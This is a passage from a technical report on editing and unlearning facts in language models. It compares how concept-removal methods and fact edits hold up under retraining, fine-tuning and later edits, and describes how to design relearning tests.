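Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $F$ is the set of directions tied to the concept, $z_i$ is one of those directions, and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of $z_i$ in $e_t$. The parameter $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit.

Suslik and colleagues removed 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and World War II, then retrained each model on a few paragraphs about the concept. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 84% before any removal. CRISP trains the model to suppress features associated with the concept, and SNMF removes such features from the MLP weights.

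| Method | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% |

Guessing would score 25%, so SNMF with EMBER left little for this retraining to recover. RMU with EMBER still regained 25 points. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, SNMF with EMBER again regained only 6 points, but it started from 38%, so it ended slightly above the 42% that CRISP with EMBER reached. Training on paragraphs about a concept may also teach the model some of the answers, so this test is less strict than the one with dates.

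EMBER, as it stands, is poorly suited to correcting a fact because it removes a whole concept, whereas a correction about Sydney should preserve what the model knows about the city's harbor and population. With SNMF, it also lowered Llama's accuracy on similar subjects from 92% to 76%. The edits covered only English tokens, so the concept might still be available in other languages.

### Edits after ordinary fine-tuning

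Fine-tuning can also weaken a correction when nobody intends it to. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, examined this in 254 configurations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They edited facts, fine-tuned the models on common-sense reasoning questions, and tested the edits again. These are success rates on ZsRE before and after fine-tuning with LoRA:

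| Model and number of edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 | 99% → 89% | 99% → 85% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | 97% → 67% | 90% → 50% |
| GPT-2 XL, 100 | 80% → 58% | 97% → 68% |
| GPT-2 XL, 10,000 | 63% → 20% | 62% → 26% |
| Llama 2 7B, 100 | 86% → 76% | 93% → 58% |
| Llama 2 7B, 10,000 | 49% → 49% | 84% → 46% |

AlphaEdit lost more than MEMIT in every row except GPT-2 XL with 10,000 edits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit's main safeguard puts its edits in little-used directions, which fine-tuning can change with barely any effect on the fine-tuning loss. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, usually did more damage than fine-tuning on common-sense questions.

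The abstract's figure for the worst case is lower, with 25.27% of the successful AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J failing after fine-tuning. But the success rate in that configuration fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, so at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed if both figures use the same scoring.

It is also uncertain how the choice of layers to train affects whether edits survive. For Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, Cheng and colleagues report an edit success rate of 90.55% after training all layers, 57.8% after training only the edited layers, and 60.3% after training only the others. They explain the lower rates by saying that training fewer layers changes each one more. However, 90.55% is also their result for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and the all-layer figure for 100 edits matches GPT-2 XL too. Their main results for Llama 2 with 1,000 edits are 49–57%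 after training all layers. If the all-layer figures in the comparison are GPT-2 XL's, training only some layers removed no more edits than training all of them. In either case, leaving the edited layers untouched didn't protect the edits.

### Whether the old answer returned

An edit can fail without the old answer coming back. On ZsRE, an edit fails when the model stops giving the new answer, whatever it gives instead. CounterFact's looser score compares only the old and new answers, and the model might output neither.

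The CounterFact scores still give some evidence of whether fine-tuning brought back the old answers or the model lost the knowledge. Before editing, Llama 2 preferred the new, false answer for 20% of the facts. If fine-tuning restored the old preferences, that share should fall back to about 20%, while a model with no preference would score about 50%. After Llama 2 was edited with AlphaEdit and all its weights were fine-tuned, it scored 48–49%, which looks more like lost knowledge than a return to the old answers. GPT-2 XL scored 19–22%, which suggests the old answers came back.

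After fine-tuning, an edited model sometimes returns to its original answer and sometimes gives a different one. One edit changed the country of an Indian television series from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model said "India" again. Another changed the place where Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, but the fine-tuned model said "London". Cheng and colleagues describe a tendency to fall back on common words but don't count how often each outcome occurred. These CounterFact edits also replaced true answers with false ones, so they don't directly test whether the correction of an error survives.

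### Erased facts that partly return

Later edits can also disturb an earlier one. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (July 2026), Schessl erased facts one after another from three small models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion weights. The method calculates which part of the weights supports a fact and subtracts much of that part, without supplying a new answer. The first fact erased was that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the next two concerned the Colosseum and insulin.

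The study reports the loss on the right answer in nats, the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A loss of $L$ corresponds to a probability of $e^{-L}$, averaged over tokens (as a geometric mean) if the answer has more than one. For the Eiffel Tower fact in Qwen2-0.5B, the figures were:

| State of the model | Loss in nats | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 95% |
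| After erasing the Eiffel Tower fact | 8.91 | 0.014% |
| After also erasing the Colosseum fact | 5.21 | 0.55% |
| After also erasing the insulin fact | 4.85 | 0.78% |

The right answer became 58 times as probable without any training on it, but its probability was still only 0.78%, so the model would almost never give it. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on the right answer fell from 13.20 to 9.88 nats, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.005%. TinyLlama showed little change, but it had barely learned the fact beforehand.

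It is unclear whether these changes reflect a surviving association. TinyLlama gave the right answer a probability of 0.24% before any edit, far more than Qwen2 did after the first erasure. That erasure may have made "Paris" less probable than it would be in a model that doesn't know the answer, and later edits may have weakened that effect. Schessl didn't report whether other cities became more probable too. The study also covers only six facts and has no repeated runs.

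The order of edits also mattered. Erasing the Eiffel Tower and Louvre facts in one order left Qwen3-0.6B with a loss of 0.85 nats on the Colosseum fact, equivalent to a probability of 43%. Erasing them in the opposite order left it with a loss of 6.50 nats, or a probability of 0.15%.

### When to repeat the tests

Schessl recommends rechecking an erasure after every later edit. The results on edit decay are a reason to recheck corrections the same way, and also after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Testers can rerun the prompts saved from the first round and again count the old error separately from other wrong answers.

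A relearning test needs many corrected errors, and testers should run it on a copy of the model that they then discard. They could retrain the copy on the old wrong answers to 80 questions and see whether the old errors return on 20 others. The errors must not share a pattern, because the copy could learn the pattern from the retraining. For example, a model retrained to name Toronto as Canada's capital and Istanbul as Turkey's could learn to name the largest city and so answer "Sydney" for Australia, even if the correction had removed that error.

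A control model that never made these errors should get the same retraining. If 12 of the 20 errors return in the corrected model and only one appears in the control, most of the 12 were probably still stored. If 11 appear in the control, the retraining probably taught them. If none appear in either model, the retraining may only have been too weak, so testers should try other formats and training settings before they treat the result as evidence of overwriting. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates for this reason and kept the best result.
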